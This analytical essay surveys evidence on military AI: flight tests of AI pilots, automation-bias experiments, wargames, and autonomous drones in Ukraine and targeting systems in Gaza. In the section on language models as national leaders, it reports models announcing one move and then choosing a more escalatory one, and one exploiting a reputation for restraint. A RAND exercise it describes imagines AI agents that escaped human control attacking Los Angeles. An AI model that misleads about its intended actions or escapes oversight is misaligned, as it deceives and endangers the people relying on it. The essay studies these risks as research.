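In *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018), Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that followers can't count on catching up cheaply by copying, because weapons have become exponentially more complex. In their account, this complexity has hindered copying more than globalisation has helped it. Imperial Germany managed to build battleships comparable to HMS *Dreadnought*, the big-gun ship that Britain launched in 1906. A century later, China struggled to match American stealth fighters, although it could draw on global trade, modern communications and cyber espionage.

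Much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, which means engineers learn it through practice and cannot fully explain it in documents. The former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen," a line the Gillis quote in an article for War on the Rocks.

The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) replies that stealth fighters are an unusually hard case. It argues that precision-guided weapons are a closer parallel to the dreadnought, and China seems to have mastered those better. States can also buy weapons they can't copy, which Gilli and Gilli do not discuss at length. Treaties against proliferation are further evidence that technical difficulty often doesn't stop a weapon from spreading. China has since mass-produced its J-20 stealth fighter, although the J-20 has not been tested in war against American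 aircraft.

Carter's remark applies to only some parts of an AI-enabled weapon. A thief can copy a trained model exactly, but the skill of training the next one is partly tacit. The sensors, engines and data links of an autonomous aircraft are also as hard to reproduce as those of any other advanced aircraft. A lead in models should therefore disappear faster than a lead in complete weapon systems.

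### How armies survive better weapons

An army can also reduce the effect of a new weapon without copying it. Stephen Biddle, a professor at Columbia University, argues that soldiers can survive very lethal weapons if they disperse, take cover, hide and coordinate different kinds of forces. He thinks how well each side uses its technology often matters more than whose technology is better. He supports this in *Back In the Trenches* (2023) by comparing tank losses in Ukraine with those of the Second World War.

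| Army | Period | Tanks lost, as a share of those it had at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1943 | 113% |
| Germany | 1944 | 122% |
| Soviet Union | 1943 | 109% |
| Soviet Union | 1944 | 80% |
| Russia and Ukraine, each | February 2022 to summer 2023 | More than 50% |

Tank losses in a year can exceed 100% because factories send new tanks to the front during that year. A longer extract of the article, on a site run by Eric Vandenbroeck, gives the German figure for 1943 and reports that Britain lost over 30% of its armour on the continent in three days of fighting in Normandy in July 1944. Even after such losses, few people concluded that the tank was obsolete.

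The Ukrainian figure covers about a year and a half, so each side was losing roughly a third or somewhat more of its original tanks per year, far below the rates of 1943 and 1944. The U.S. Army's *Historical Armor Losses* later put Russia's losses at 121–143% of the operational tanks it had before the invasion, but those losses took several years, while Germany lost 122% in one year.

Loss rates are an imperfect measure of how much a weapon has changed war. If drones make driving near the front so dangerous that commanders hide their tanks, an army loses fewer tanks because drones are effective. Biddle would count hiding the tanks as successful adaptation. But an army that can't use its tanks to attack has still lost much of their value.

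The speed of the front is similarly ambiguous. CSIS (2025) found that Russian forces advanced an average of 50 metres a day in areas such as Kharkiv, while French and British forces advanced 80 metres a day on the Somme in 1916. This supports Biddle's view that new technology has not brought back quick breakthroughs, but the technology may still have mattered, since drones may be one reason the front moves so slowly. In *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine*, Biddle calls the change under way evolutionary and says that the American military must continue to adapt.

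### Drones before 2022

Calcara and colleagues applied Biddle's argument to air warfare. They studied the wars in Libya (2019–2020), Syria (2011–2021) and Nagorno-Karabakh (2020), where drones were especially prominent, and focused on large drones that weigh over 600 kilograms and can stay in the air for many hours. If drones favour attackers, the drones should suffer few losses to air defences, hit defended targets or systematically destroy the defences. If drones help the weak, weaker and losing sides should rely on them most. If drones replace close combat, ground troops should matter much less than before. They found none of these effects in any of the three wars.

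Nagorno-Karabakh is the hardest case for them, because Azerbaijan used drones heavily and won. Azerbaijan first converted old An-2 biplanes to remote control and flew them towards Armenian positions as bait. Armenian crews turned on their radars to track the biplanes, revealing the radars' locations, and Azerbaijan attacked the radars with missiles and exploding drones. Turkish jamming equipment blinded other radars. Azerbaijan's Turkish-made TB2 drones could then fly at little risk, often above the reach of Armenia's outdated missiles, and Armenia shot down only two of them. Late in the war, Armenia received better jammers and missiles, and the drones became less effective.

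Azerbaijan was also the stronger side. The two countries had spent about the same on defence in 2000, but by 2020 Azerbaijan was spending $2.2 billion and Armenia $638 million. In the most important battle, for the town of Shusha, about 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched for five days through forests and ravines, then fought at close range in fog that kept the drones away.

The study's explanation is hard to refute, because it can attribute success to skilled use and failure to lack of skill. The evidence is more convincing where one side changed its behaviour during the fighting. In Syria's Idlib province, Turkey located Syrian soldiers by hacking their phones. When the Syrians stopped using phones and sent messages on paper, Turkey quickly lost its advantage.

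The war in Ukraine has supported the study's conclusions about large drones but also shown how much the study left out. *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology*, written in July 2022 by four of the study's five authors, again stressed how vulnerable large drones are to air defences. The same four repeated the point about the TB2 and the American Reaper in *Military drones, air defence, and the hider-finder competition in air warfare* (2023). But ChinaTalk's *Ukraine's Drone War* attributes about 80% of casualties in Ukraine to drones, many of them small, cheap models outside the study's scope. Ukraine's heavy reliance on drones fits the theory that they help the weaker side, but Russia relies heavily on them too. Pettyjohn (2024), in *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion*, still concluded that drones would not determine who wins.

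### How much a few cases can show

None of the five leads allowed a state to defeat every rival with acceptable losses, but five cases cannot rule out much. Even if 45% of major military technologies gave their first owner that kind of superiority, a random sample of five would contain no example about 5% of the time.

These five cases are not a random sample, because historians and strategists write most about weapons that had spectacular results. This makes new technology look more powerful than it usually is. The list also has too few wars between industrial states and states without modern industry, which often produced lasting dominance. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British and Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 opponents and lost about 50 of its own soldiers. European empires kept this kind of advantage for decades because most of their opponents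 could not manufacture such weapons. Research on drones has a similar problem. *The drone revolution* argues that most studies of drones' military effectiveness concern American interventions, which offer few lessons for other wars.

AI may also differ from earlier technologies because it could speed up invention. But faster invention would not have removed the obstacles in some of these cases. In 1948 the United States already had the atomic bomb, but it had few of them and little wish to use them, and in 1940 both sides already had tanks. History would be a much poorer guide if AI could also build and operate the weapons, because none of these earlier technologies could.

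## Flight tests, experiments and wargames

Tests of autonomous machines provide more direct evidence of what AI adds than history does. But they leave out much of what makes war difficult, such as an enemy trying to deceive the machine or kill its operator.

### AI pilots

In August 2020, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held simulated dogfights between F-16 fighters flown by AI programs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that Heron Systems' program beat those of seven rival companies. It then beat a human F-16 pilot, a recent graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course, by five fights to none. The conditions favoured the program. It had perfect information about both aircraft, as Aviation Today (2020) noted, whereas a real pilot has to work out where the enemy is. According to The Washington Times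 (2024), the program had also not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe, so it could attempt passes that a human would have to break off in training.

DARPA and the Air Force then put AI pilots into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, during which engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. At first the AI fought computer-generated opponents, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing* (2025). In September 2023 it flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour.

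Neither DARPA nor the Air Force Research Laboratory disclosed who won. Edwards Air Force Base, which hosted the flights, presented them as proof that AI whose responses are not fully predictable can fly safely. Safe flight is an achievement, but it isn't evidence that the AI would win a fight.

The newest tests address the unrealistic information used in 2020. In April 2026, an AI agent flying the X-62A intercepted a real jet trainer, a T-38, using live data from an infrared sensor, so it had to handle real measurement errors. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights and notes that earlier tests relied heavily on simulated sensor data. But it mentions no jamming, decoys or return fire, and following a lone trainer is much easier than finding several fighters that are trying to hide. Army Recognition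 describes other X-62A tests in which Lockheed Martin's software practised evading missiles, as a last resort for an aircraft that has strayed into danger.

AI can now also fly a standard F-16. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced flights of one fitted with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. Because the kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged, the Air Force could in principle convert aircraft it already owns. The pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the AI. DARPA's programme manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, said many hard questions remain about how far anyone can trust combat AI in the "extreme fog and friction" of modern war. The next phase is meant to test several AI-flown aircraft together and to prepare for long-range fights.

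Uncrewed combat aircraft have also begun to fire missiles in trials. In December 2025, Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat destroyed a target drone over Australia. A crewed fighter supplied the targeting data, and an operator aboard another aircraft authorised the shot.

In all these trials, people decided in advance who the opponent was. The AI tracked the opponent and manoeuvred, which are the parts of an attack that engineers find easiest to automate. Flying one aircraft against one known opponent is also a poor test of a swarm, whose members have to divide up targets and avoid each other while an enemy jams their communications. The flights make autonomous combat aircraft look considerably more feasible than they did in 2020, but provide little evidence about battles fought mainly between machines.

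### Whether a human approver is a real check

Armed forces that deploy such machines may still require a person to approve each attack. That approval prevents errors only if the person notices and rejects the machine's mistakes. Psychologists call the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies "automation bias."

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds they played ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or entirely obscured. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers described its source as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, either extensively tested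 or still in training, and randomised whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. Advice that is right half the time will contradict people in about half the rounds, however good they are at the task. So if participants rarely changed an answer that the advice confirmed, they changed their answer in almost half of the rounds in which it contradicted them.

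Some of this deference was sensible, because participants did little better than guessing in the practice rounds. They correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five with no time limit, and guessing would have given 2.5. Horowitz and Kahn defend using ordinary adults on the grounds that fairly junior personnel do this kind of identification in real armed forces. But those personnel train for the job, so they might defer less.

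Deference to AI first rose with familiarity and then fell. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 19% for the least familiar participants, rose to 29%, and fell to 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this is because people with a little knowledge overestimate how well they understand AI, while people with more recognise its limits. If so, a short introductory course could make approvers less careful. However, the evidence about experts is thin, because only 25 of 9,016 participants got full marks on both of the survey's questions about AI.

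Poor human performance also limits what approval can achieve. Suppose that software identifies 90% of aircraft correctly, and a reviewer with the same information is right 53% of the time, as participants were in practice. Accuracy falls to 53% if the reviewer overrules the software whenever they disagree, and stays at 90% if the reviewer always agrees, in which case the review adds nothing. The reviewer is a useful check only if they have information that the software lacks, such as that a friendly patrol is due to return by the same route, and time to use it.

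Habit can worsen people's deference to automated systems. Horowitz and Kahn write that failures in the Patriot air-defence missile's automated tracking and identification systems, along with the units' habit of defaulting to automatic settings, contributed to two accidents that killed three people in 2003.

People sometimes rely too little on AI. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own judgement. But they also made less effort when the AI was confident. A reviewer can therefore disregard the software's correct predictions and also fail to check its wrong ones carefully. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy was to automate the cases in which the AI was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people. Enemy decoys would make that policy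 riskier in war.

### Robots in wargames

Wargames can include enemies who adapt. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) modified a commercial tabletop game for RAND in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*. American and Russian army companies, units of roughly a hundred or more soldiers, fought with and without AI. The new rules covered remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles, as well as countermeasures such as jamming.

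Opponents could easily exploit weaknesses in remotely operated vehicles that autonomous and crewed vehicles did not share. This is only weak evidence that jamming pushes armies towards autonomy, because the designers had written the effects of jamming into the rules. The players' own tactics are more informative. Players sent robots ahead as armed scouts and often used them openly as bait, which suggests that commanders might value robots more for being expendable than for their judgement. The discussions also showed which limitations engineers would have to fix before commanders would accept the machines.

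In another RAND wargame from 2020, forces used many autonomous systems, and the speed of the machines led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems to signal resolve. A real opponent might not notice such a signal, just as inspectors would struggle to verify human approval.

### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have also let language models make the decisions. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of countries in simplified conflicts, and several tended to escalate. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, were very sensitive to how the scenario was framed, and did not properly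 account for differences between opponents. Payne objects that such studies typically use single decisions or simple payoffs, so players have no chance to build a reputation or learn.

Payne, of King's College London, therefore ran longer games with three newer models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played the leader of a nuclear-armed superpower. The 21 games had 329 turns in total. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended action, and then chose an action that could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew that this was an accident.

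Each model played 14 times, counting the game against its own copy as two. The table shows how many of those times it reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear alerts or posturing | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |

Gemini chose all-out war once, and no other model chose it. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from the accident rule, although the model had already chosen extreme actions, one of which was an expanded nuclear campaign. The count for all-out war includes accidents, so the other columns may also overstate what the models chose.

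Threats seldom worked. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. Payne calls this puzzling and suggests that training may have made concessions harder to choose than escalation.

The models' announcements were often misleading. When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. At medium levels of escalation, it went further than announced in 70% of cases, and at high levels in 60%. Its opponents did not adjust, although the pattern was visible in the record available to them. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time, so its opponents had less reason to rely on them at any level.

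Payne also says GPT-5.2 exploited a reputation for restraint. In one game it behaved passively for 18 turns, then escalated dramatically on the last one. It announced an expanded nuclear campaign and chose that option, but an accident turned the campaign into all-out war. The attack surprised Gemini, which expected another bluff after the earlier restraint. Because GPT-5.2 had truthfully announced its intended move, the episode is weaker evidence of planned deception than Claude's pattern.

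Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than any other model's. Against other models, it won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one setting can be dangerous in another. However, deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the scenario's story.

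The prompts also suggested some of the behaviour that Payne attributes to the models. Gemini wrote that "my reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait," but it had been told that its leader was unpredictable. Every match in the games about a rising power included arguments for acting before the opportunity passed, but the model playing the rising power had been told that the opportunity might not return. It is therefore hard to tell whether the models were showing strategic tendencies of their own or following their prompts.

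These games are therefore better evidence about the risks of taking a model's advice than about how governments would behave. No people played in the tournament, and the models had nothing real at stake. Payne says defence ministries are exploring uses such as intelligence analysis and scenario planning, and letting a model decide on a nuclear launch would go much further. But a model that never suggests concessions could narrow the options leaders consider, even if they make every decision themselves.

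Some exercises pit people against models. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a bipartisan group of members of the US Congress played Washington, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. This is an inexpensive way to give politicians an opponent that reacts. But past operations may be a poor guide to what China would do in an unprecedented crisis. If the agent is more aggressive than Chinese leaders would be, the exercise could teach lawmakers to expect the wrong moves.

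### The day after AGI

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants play senior American officials who must advise the president during an AI crisis. Each two-hour session involves 10 to 16 people and is set 12 to 18 months in the future. Participants respond to a first set of events, and then the facilitators change the situation, usually for the worse. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI reports running hundreds of such simulations.

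*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of "Two Moonshots," the scenario closest to the debate about AI dominance. In the scenario, China begins a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Later, an American company claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for support. Participants who thought the first state to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action, even if it made relations with China less stable. Such action would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

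Participants gave opposite advice in response to the same news, depending on what they already believed about AGI. This fits Mueller's argument that leaders' beliefs could matter more for peace than what AGI can do. It also suggests that governments would benefit from being able to check a company's claims about AGI before a crisis, which participants asked for.

Uncertainty about who was responsible had a similar effect in "Robot Insurgency," a game that Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran four times and describe in *Infinite Potential*. In the game, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and participants did not know who had caused it. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If an AI that had escaped human control was responsible, they wanted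 China's help to lock down networks. Preparing to confront China would make cooperating with it very hard, so a wrong guess could be disastrous. A week later in the game, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack.

Participants could still agree on some steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and protecting military communications. But they didn't know the answers to more basic questions, such as which machines the government could shut down or which infrastructure it should disconnect first.

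How much weight these reactions deserve depends partly on who took part. Of the 50 places in the four runs of "Robot Insurgency," current or former government officials filled 17 and analysts filled 33. One of the four groups had no current or former senior official. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten later exercises about a virus designed with AI, with 119 participants. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that used the same method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The scenarios in both papers concern misuse and safety rather than war between states.

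Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on the experience of the people who ran 43 games of another exercise, "Intelligence Rising," over four years. They report that races to develop AI repeatedly destabilised the simulated world and that international cooperation was crucial to reducing catastrophic risks. Many groups of players fell into similar patterns under these rules, but different rules might have produced different patterns.

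### Why a wargame cannot give a probability

A wargame begins with a crisis that its designers have chosen. The chance that such a crisis leads to escalation in the real world is

$$P(\text{crisis and escalation}) = P(\text{crisis}) \times P(\text{escalation} \mid \text{crisis}).$$

At best, the game provides evidence about the second factor, the chance that the crisis escalates if it happens. Suppose eight out of ten groups escalate and real leaders would behave the same way. The chance of escalation through this crisis is then 0.8% if the crisis has a 1% chance of happening, and 16% if it has a 20% chance. Playing the game another hundred times would not help to estimate how likely the crisis is.

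Even the second factor is uncertain, because players know nobody will die and may take risks they would refuse in office. The number of games is also usually small. Claude never reached all-out war in 14 appearances, but a player with a 19% chance of doing so each time would still avoid it in all 14 about one time in 20. Conditions can also change between games. RAND made small changes to "Robot Insurgency" between runs to sharpen the discussion, which is sensible for learning from the players but makes it harder to treat the runs as a sample.

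Wargames are more useful for finding problems that planners have missed. Smith and colleagues recommend them when nobody yet knows which factors in a problem matter or how they affect each other. A single game can show that a plan depends on information the government doesn't have, or that two sensible policies conflict. Finding such problems is valuable even if the crisis in the game is unlikely, provided that preparing for it is cheap. RAND's Rich Girven says the purpose of the exercises is preparedness rather than prediction.

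## What the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran show

Wars provide evidence that tests and wargames cannot, but much of it comes from arms makers, who have reason to exaggerate to win orders, and from armies, which keep their methods secret. A drone that explodes also destroys much of the evidence of how it found its target.

### Terminal guidance and the people behind each drone

Many drones in Ukraine let software take control for the last 500 metres of an attack, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). At 50 metres a second, that is about ten seconds of flight. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) gives an eyewitness account of a test outside Kyiv of one such drone, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. A pilot steered the drone by hand and selected a moving car as the target. Once the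 software had locked on, he let go of the control stick and the drone flew itself to the car. Dozens of Ukrainian units use this model.

Target locking seems to make a large difference, although the Kyiv Independent compares it to the focus tracking in an ordinary digital camera and does not consider it a technological revolution. According to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher and former adviser to the Ukrainian government, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, claimed a similar rise, from 20% to 80%, for one brigade that used his products. However, he sells the guidance and called his results preliminary. Units may also save their best drones for their best opportunities, which would make the guidance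 look better than it is.

Drones that attack by themselves once a person has picked the target are less accurate than skilled humans, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. Bondar's figures can still be right, because an expert with a clear video link may beat the software while an average pilot facing a jammer does not. Jamming is not the only cause of the gap between her two hit rates. Hills, distance and the curvature of the Earth also cut radio links, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out, and pilots sometimes miss.

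Even a small drone needs a crew, which CSIS puts at three to six people for a typical strike: a pilot for each drone, an operator watching the sensors and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack. Better guidance saves the crew time because they need fewer missions to hit a target. In the table, one person taking part in one mission is one "person-mission."

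| Hit rate | Drones used per hit | Person-missions per hit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 30–60 |
| 20% | 5 | 15–30 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 4–9 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 4–8 |

If Bondar's figures are roughly right, terminal guidance reduces the work needed for each hit by at least two-thirds, although a person still chooses every target. That eases the shortage of operators, which is one of the main pressures to let machines choose targets.

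The pressure on manpower returns if the number of drones keeps growing. A Pentagon official quoted in NV's *БПЛА наносят оккупантам 95% потерь на фронте* expected Ukraine to build six to seven million small attack drones in 2026, or about 500,000 a month. If each team flies five missions a day, using them all would take about 3,300 teams, or 10,000 to 20,000 people, before allowing for rest, training and casualties. Ukraine can find that many people, but ten times as many drones would need up to 200,000, which would be very hard to find in a country already short of soldiers.

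It is unclear how many of these drones have AI guidance. Bondar estimated that Ukraine's unpublished goal was for at least half the drones it bought in 2025 to have it, up from 0.5% (Breaking Defense, March 2025).

Drones now do most of the killing at the front. CSIS estimates that they carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides. Herald Business' *Future wars will be fought between AI-powered autonomous drones* reports that Fedorov attributes about 95% of Russian losses along the front to Ukrainian drones, though he had built his career on them. These figures are evidence of how much uncrewed weapons matter, but most of those weapons have human pilots. Russia also relies heavily on drones for long-range attacks, and launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 missiles at Ukrainian cities in October 2025. An ordinary Shahed has no pilot, but people choose its target by entering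 coordinates before launch.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya, a mass-produced fixed-wing drone, exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Ukraine's state news agency first reported two dead and nine injured, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*. The New York Times described the drone as fully autonomous in an August investigation.

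The investigation relied on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic specialists who had examined the wreckage of this drone and others. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises their findings. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three civilians flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The investigators found Jetson Orin modules inside the drones, small computers that the American company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. The modules had no encryption, so the investigators could view the stored terrain images and read the code. They said the code showed which kinds of object the software had learned to recognise and attack.

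People chose the petrol station and sent the drone there. On the final approach, the software chose which object at the station to hit, probably propane tanks. But the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The immediate cause of the deaths was therefore a flying error, which a pilot with a video link might have avoided. Even a perfect flight, though, would have ended with an explosion at the civilian petrol station that people had chosen, probably among propane tanks.

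The evidence is good but incomplete. The missing antennas indicate that nobody was steering the drone at the end, but a drone flying to stored coordinates wouldn't need an antenna either. The code is better evidence that the software could select an object, but everyone reported to have examined it was on the Ukrainian side. Nvidia confirmed that it made the modules in the Times's photographs, which identifies the hardware but not what the software did. Those modules came from two other drones, and the Times published no photographs of the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. Because that drone hit a wall, the point of impact doesn't confirm which object it had chosen.

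Russia was therefore very likely sending drones designed to pick their own aim points, though it is somewhat less certain that this drone did so on 6 July. According to The Insider, Bondar called the incident the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians.

Whether the drone counts as an autonomous weapon depends on what its target was. If the target was the petrol station, the software only chose where to hit it, which is not much more than terminal guidance. If the station was the area to search, the software selected the target. The standard definition supports the second reading, because the operators did not know which object the drone would attack. Dubow (2026) wrote in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, an opinion article for The Moscow Times, that the drone "determined targets on its own," but this leaves out the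 most important decision, which people made before the launch.

### Claims of earlier autonomous killings

Ukraine may have used such drones to kill before Russia did. Fedorov told The New York Times that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. He also said Ukraine had recently tested a fully autonomous system against fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Meduza notes that nobody has reported deaths from the Crimean tests.

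According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy claimed that ten drones cut their communications near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, then searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them without a human decision to attack. Kyiv has not confirmed this and officially says it does not field weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves.

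Fedorov and Kokhanovskyy may have been describing the same event rather than two separate ones. Fedorov's account deserves more weight because he was already a senior minister in 2024, responsible for digital technology. But he also had a motive to present such weapons as proven, since he was campaigning for Ukraine to build more of them. Small Wars Journal points out that a drone without a data link may leave no operator's log or video of the attack, which makes claims like these hard to confirm or disprove.

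Experts cited in an August AFP report carried by Al-Monitor (2026) said there had been no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to target humans directly. The findings from Zaporizhzhia are consistent with this, because the software there was apparently looking for propane tanks. The 2024 reports, if confirmed, would contradict it.

The reports from 2024 also make it hard to say when autonomous targeting began. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine learning generally still needed an operator to identify the target. In March 2025, Bondar said in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that there were no "killer robots" on the battlefield yet. But according to Tom's Hardware, Russia had been using the V2U, a drone designed to find its own targets, since February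 2025. If Fedorov is right, Ukraine had used such drones even earlier. Outside experts may therefore learn of a new use of autonomy only months or years after it happens.

### Positions taken without infantry

On 14 April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukraine had captured a Russian position using only ground robots and aerial drones. Voice of America quotes him as saying that the Russians surrendered and Ukraine suffered no losses. He did not say who or what controlled the machines. Operators remotely steered every machine in the attack near Lyptsi in December 2024, and they probably steered these too.

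Until recently, Ukraine's ground robots mostly carried supplies, evacuated wounded soldiers and laid or cleared mines. They now take part in more of the fighting. In January 2026, according to Voice of America, media reported that Ukrainian troops had captured three Russian soldiers in Zaporizhzhia with a single ground robot. Taking prisoners this way doesn't require much autonomy, because an operator can watch through the robot's camera and wait for the soldiers to come out.

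Fedorov seems to think the harder task is still ahead. In September 2026, he set a goal of taking a Russian position without infantry within a year, according to YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026). He was defence minister during the April operation, so he must have known about it. The goal may have been only for his new robot project, or he may have meant a harder kind of attack. Robots that can take a trench from three exhausted men may be useless against a fortified village, though both count as a "position".

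### How much autonomy is routine

The monitoring group Autonomous Weapons Watch found that, as of August 2026, no weapon system in routine operational use acted fully autonomously from detection to strike. The Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg reported the finding in November, during the treaty talks in Geneva. The group also found that armed forces were automating more of the steps, such as classifying and ranking targets, planning routes and recommending attacks, though people formally remained at certain points in the process.

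CSIS similarly concludes that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy," meaning a drone that can take a goal and work out everything else on board. Yet the same paper describes Russia's V2U as fully autonomous and says Russia is already fielding such systems. These statements are consistent only if "fully autonomous" means that a drone can choose its own target, while "end-to-end" means that it can also plan its route, navigate without satellites and decide how to strike. The Molniya that hit Zaporizhzhia would not meet the end-to-end standard, because people programmed its destination.

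Azhnyuk, who runs one of Ukraine's leading makers of AI drones, still describes drones that choose their own targets as a possibility "some years in the future," according to NPR. This is further evidence that Ukraine does not routinely use them. But he also says the same simple image recognition can help a drone navigate, fly to a target or choose one, so the obstacle may not be mainly technical.

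### Target lists in Gaza

In Gaza, Israel has used software to decide whom and what to consider attacking, a much earlier stage than in Zaporizhzhia, where Russia's software made its choice in the last moments of an attack. Lavender, a decision-support system, rated people by their links to armed groups. It produced 37,000 names within the first few weeks of the war that began on 7 October 2023, according to Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots*. Another system, the Gospel, generated target lists, and "Where's Daddy?" tracked people's locations before a strike.

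The main claims about how the army used Lavender come from The Guardian and from +972 Magazine, which interviewed Israeli intelligence officers. According to Vesti.bg, human review of a target may have lasted only 20 seconds early in the war. +972 also reported that the army struck suspected Hamas fighters in their homes, where they were easiest to find, which greatly increased the number of civilians killed. Its sources put Lavender's error rate at about one name in ten.

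Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, so ten officers could finish in less than a day of continuous work. At ten minutes each, they would need almost 26 days. If one name in ten was wrong, the list contained about 3,700 mistakes. In 20 seconds, a reviewer could hardly check whether a man's pattern of phone calls meant that he was a fighter, so even a reviewer who wasn't prone to automation bias would mostly have to accept the software's conclusion.

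Israeli experts dispute this account, according to Vesti.bg. They say the army used AI-generated data only in the early stages of its decisions, and that Lavender is a tool that helps analysts. Both accounts could be partly true, because practice may have varied between units and over time. The most useful evidence would be how often analysts removed names from the list. Lavender was an aid if they rejected, say, a third of the names after checking other intelligence, but it was in effect choosing the targets if they rejected almost none.

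Reports about AI in Gaza can also exaggerate how much of the targeting depended on it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) specifies that only some of the automated digital tools the organisation researched there use AI. A simple database that miscounts the people left in a neighbourhood could cause as many deaths as a machine learning system.

Mother Jones reports that the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets in real time between October 2023 and the end of 2025. Even 200,000 would average about 245 a day. Israel may have attacked far fewer targets than the AI detected.

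### A thousand targets a day in Iran

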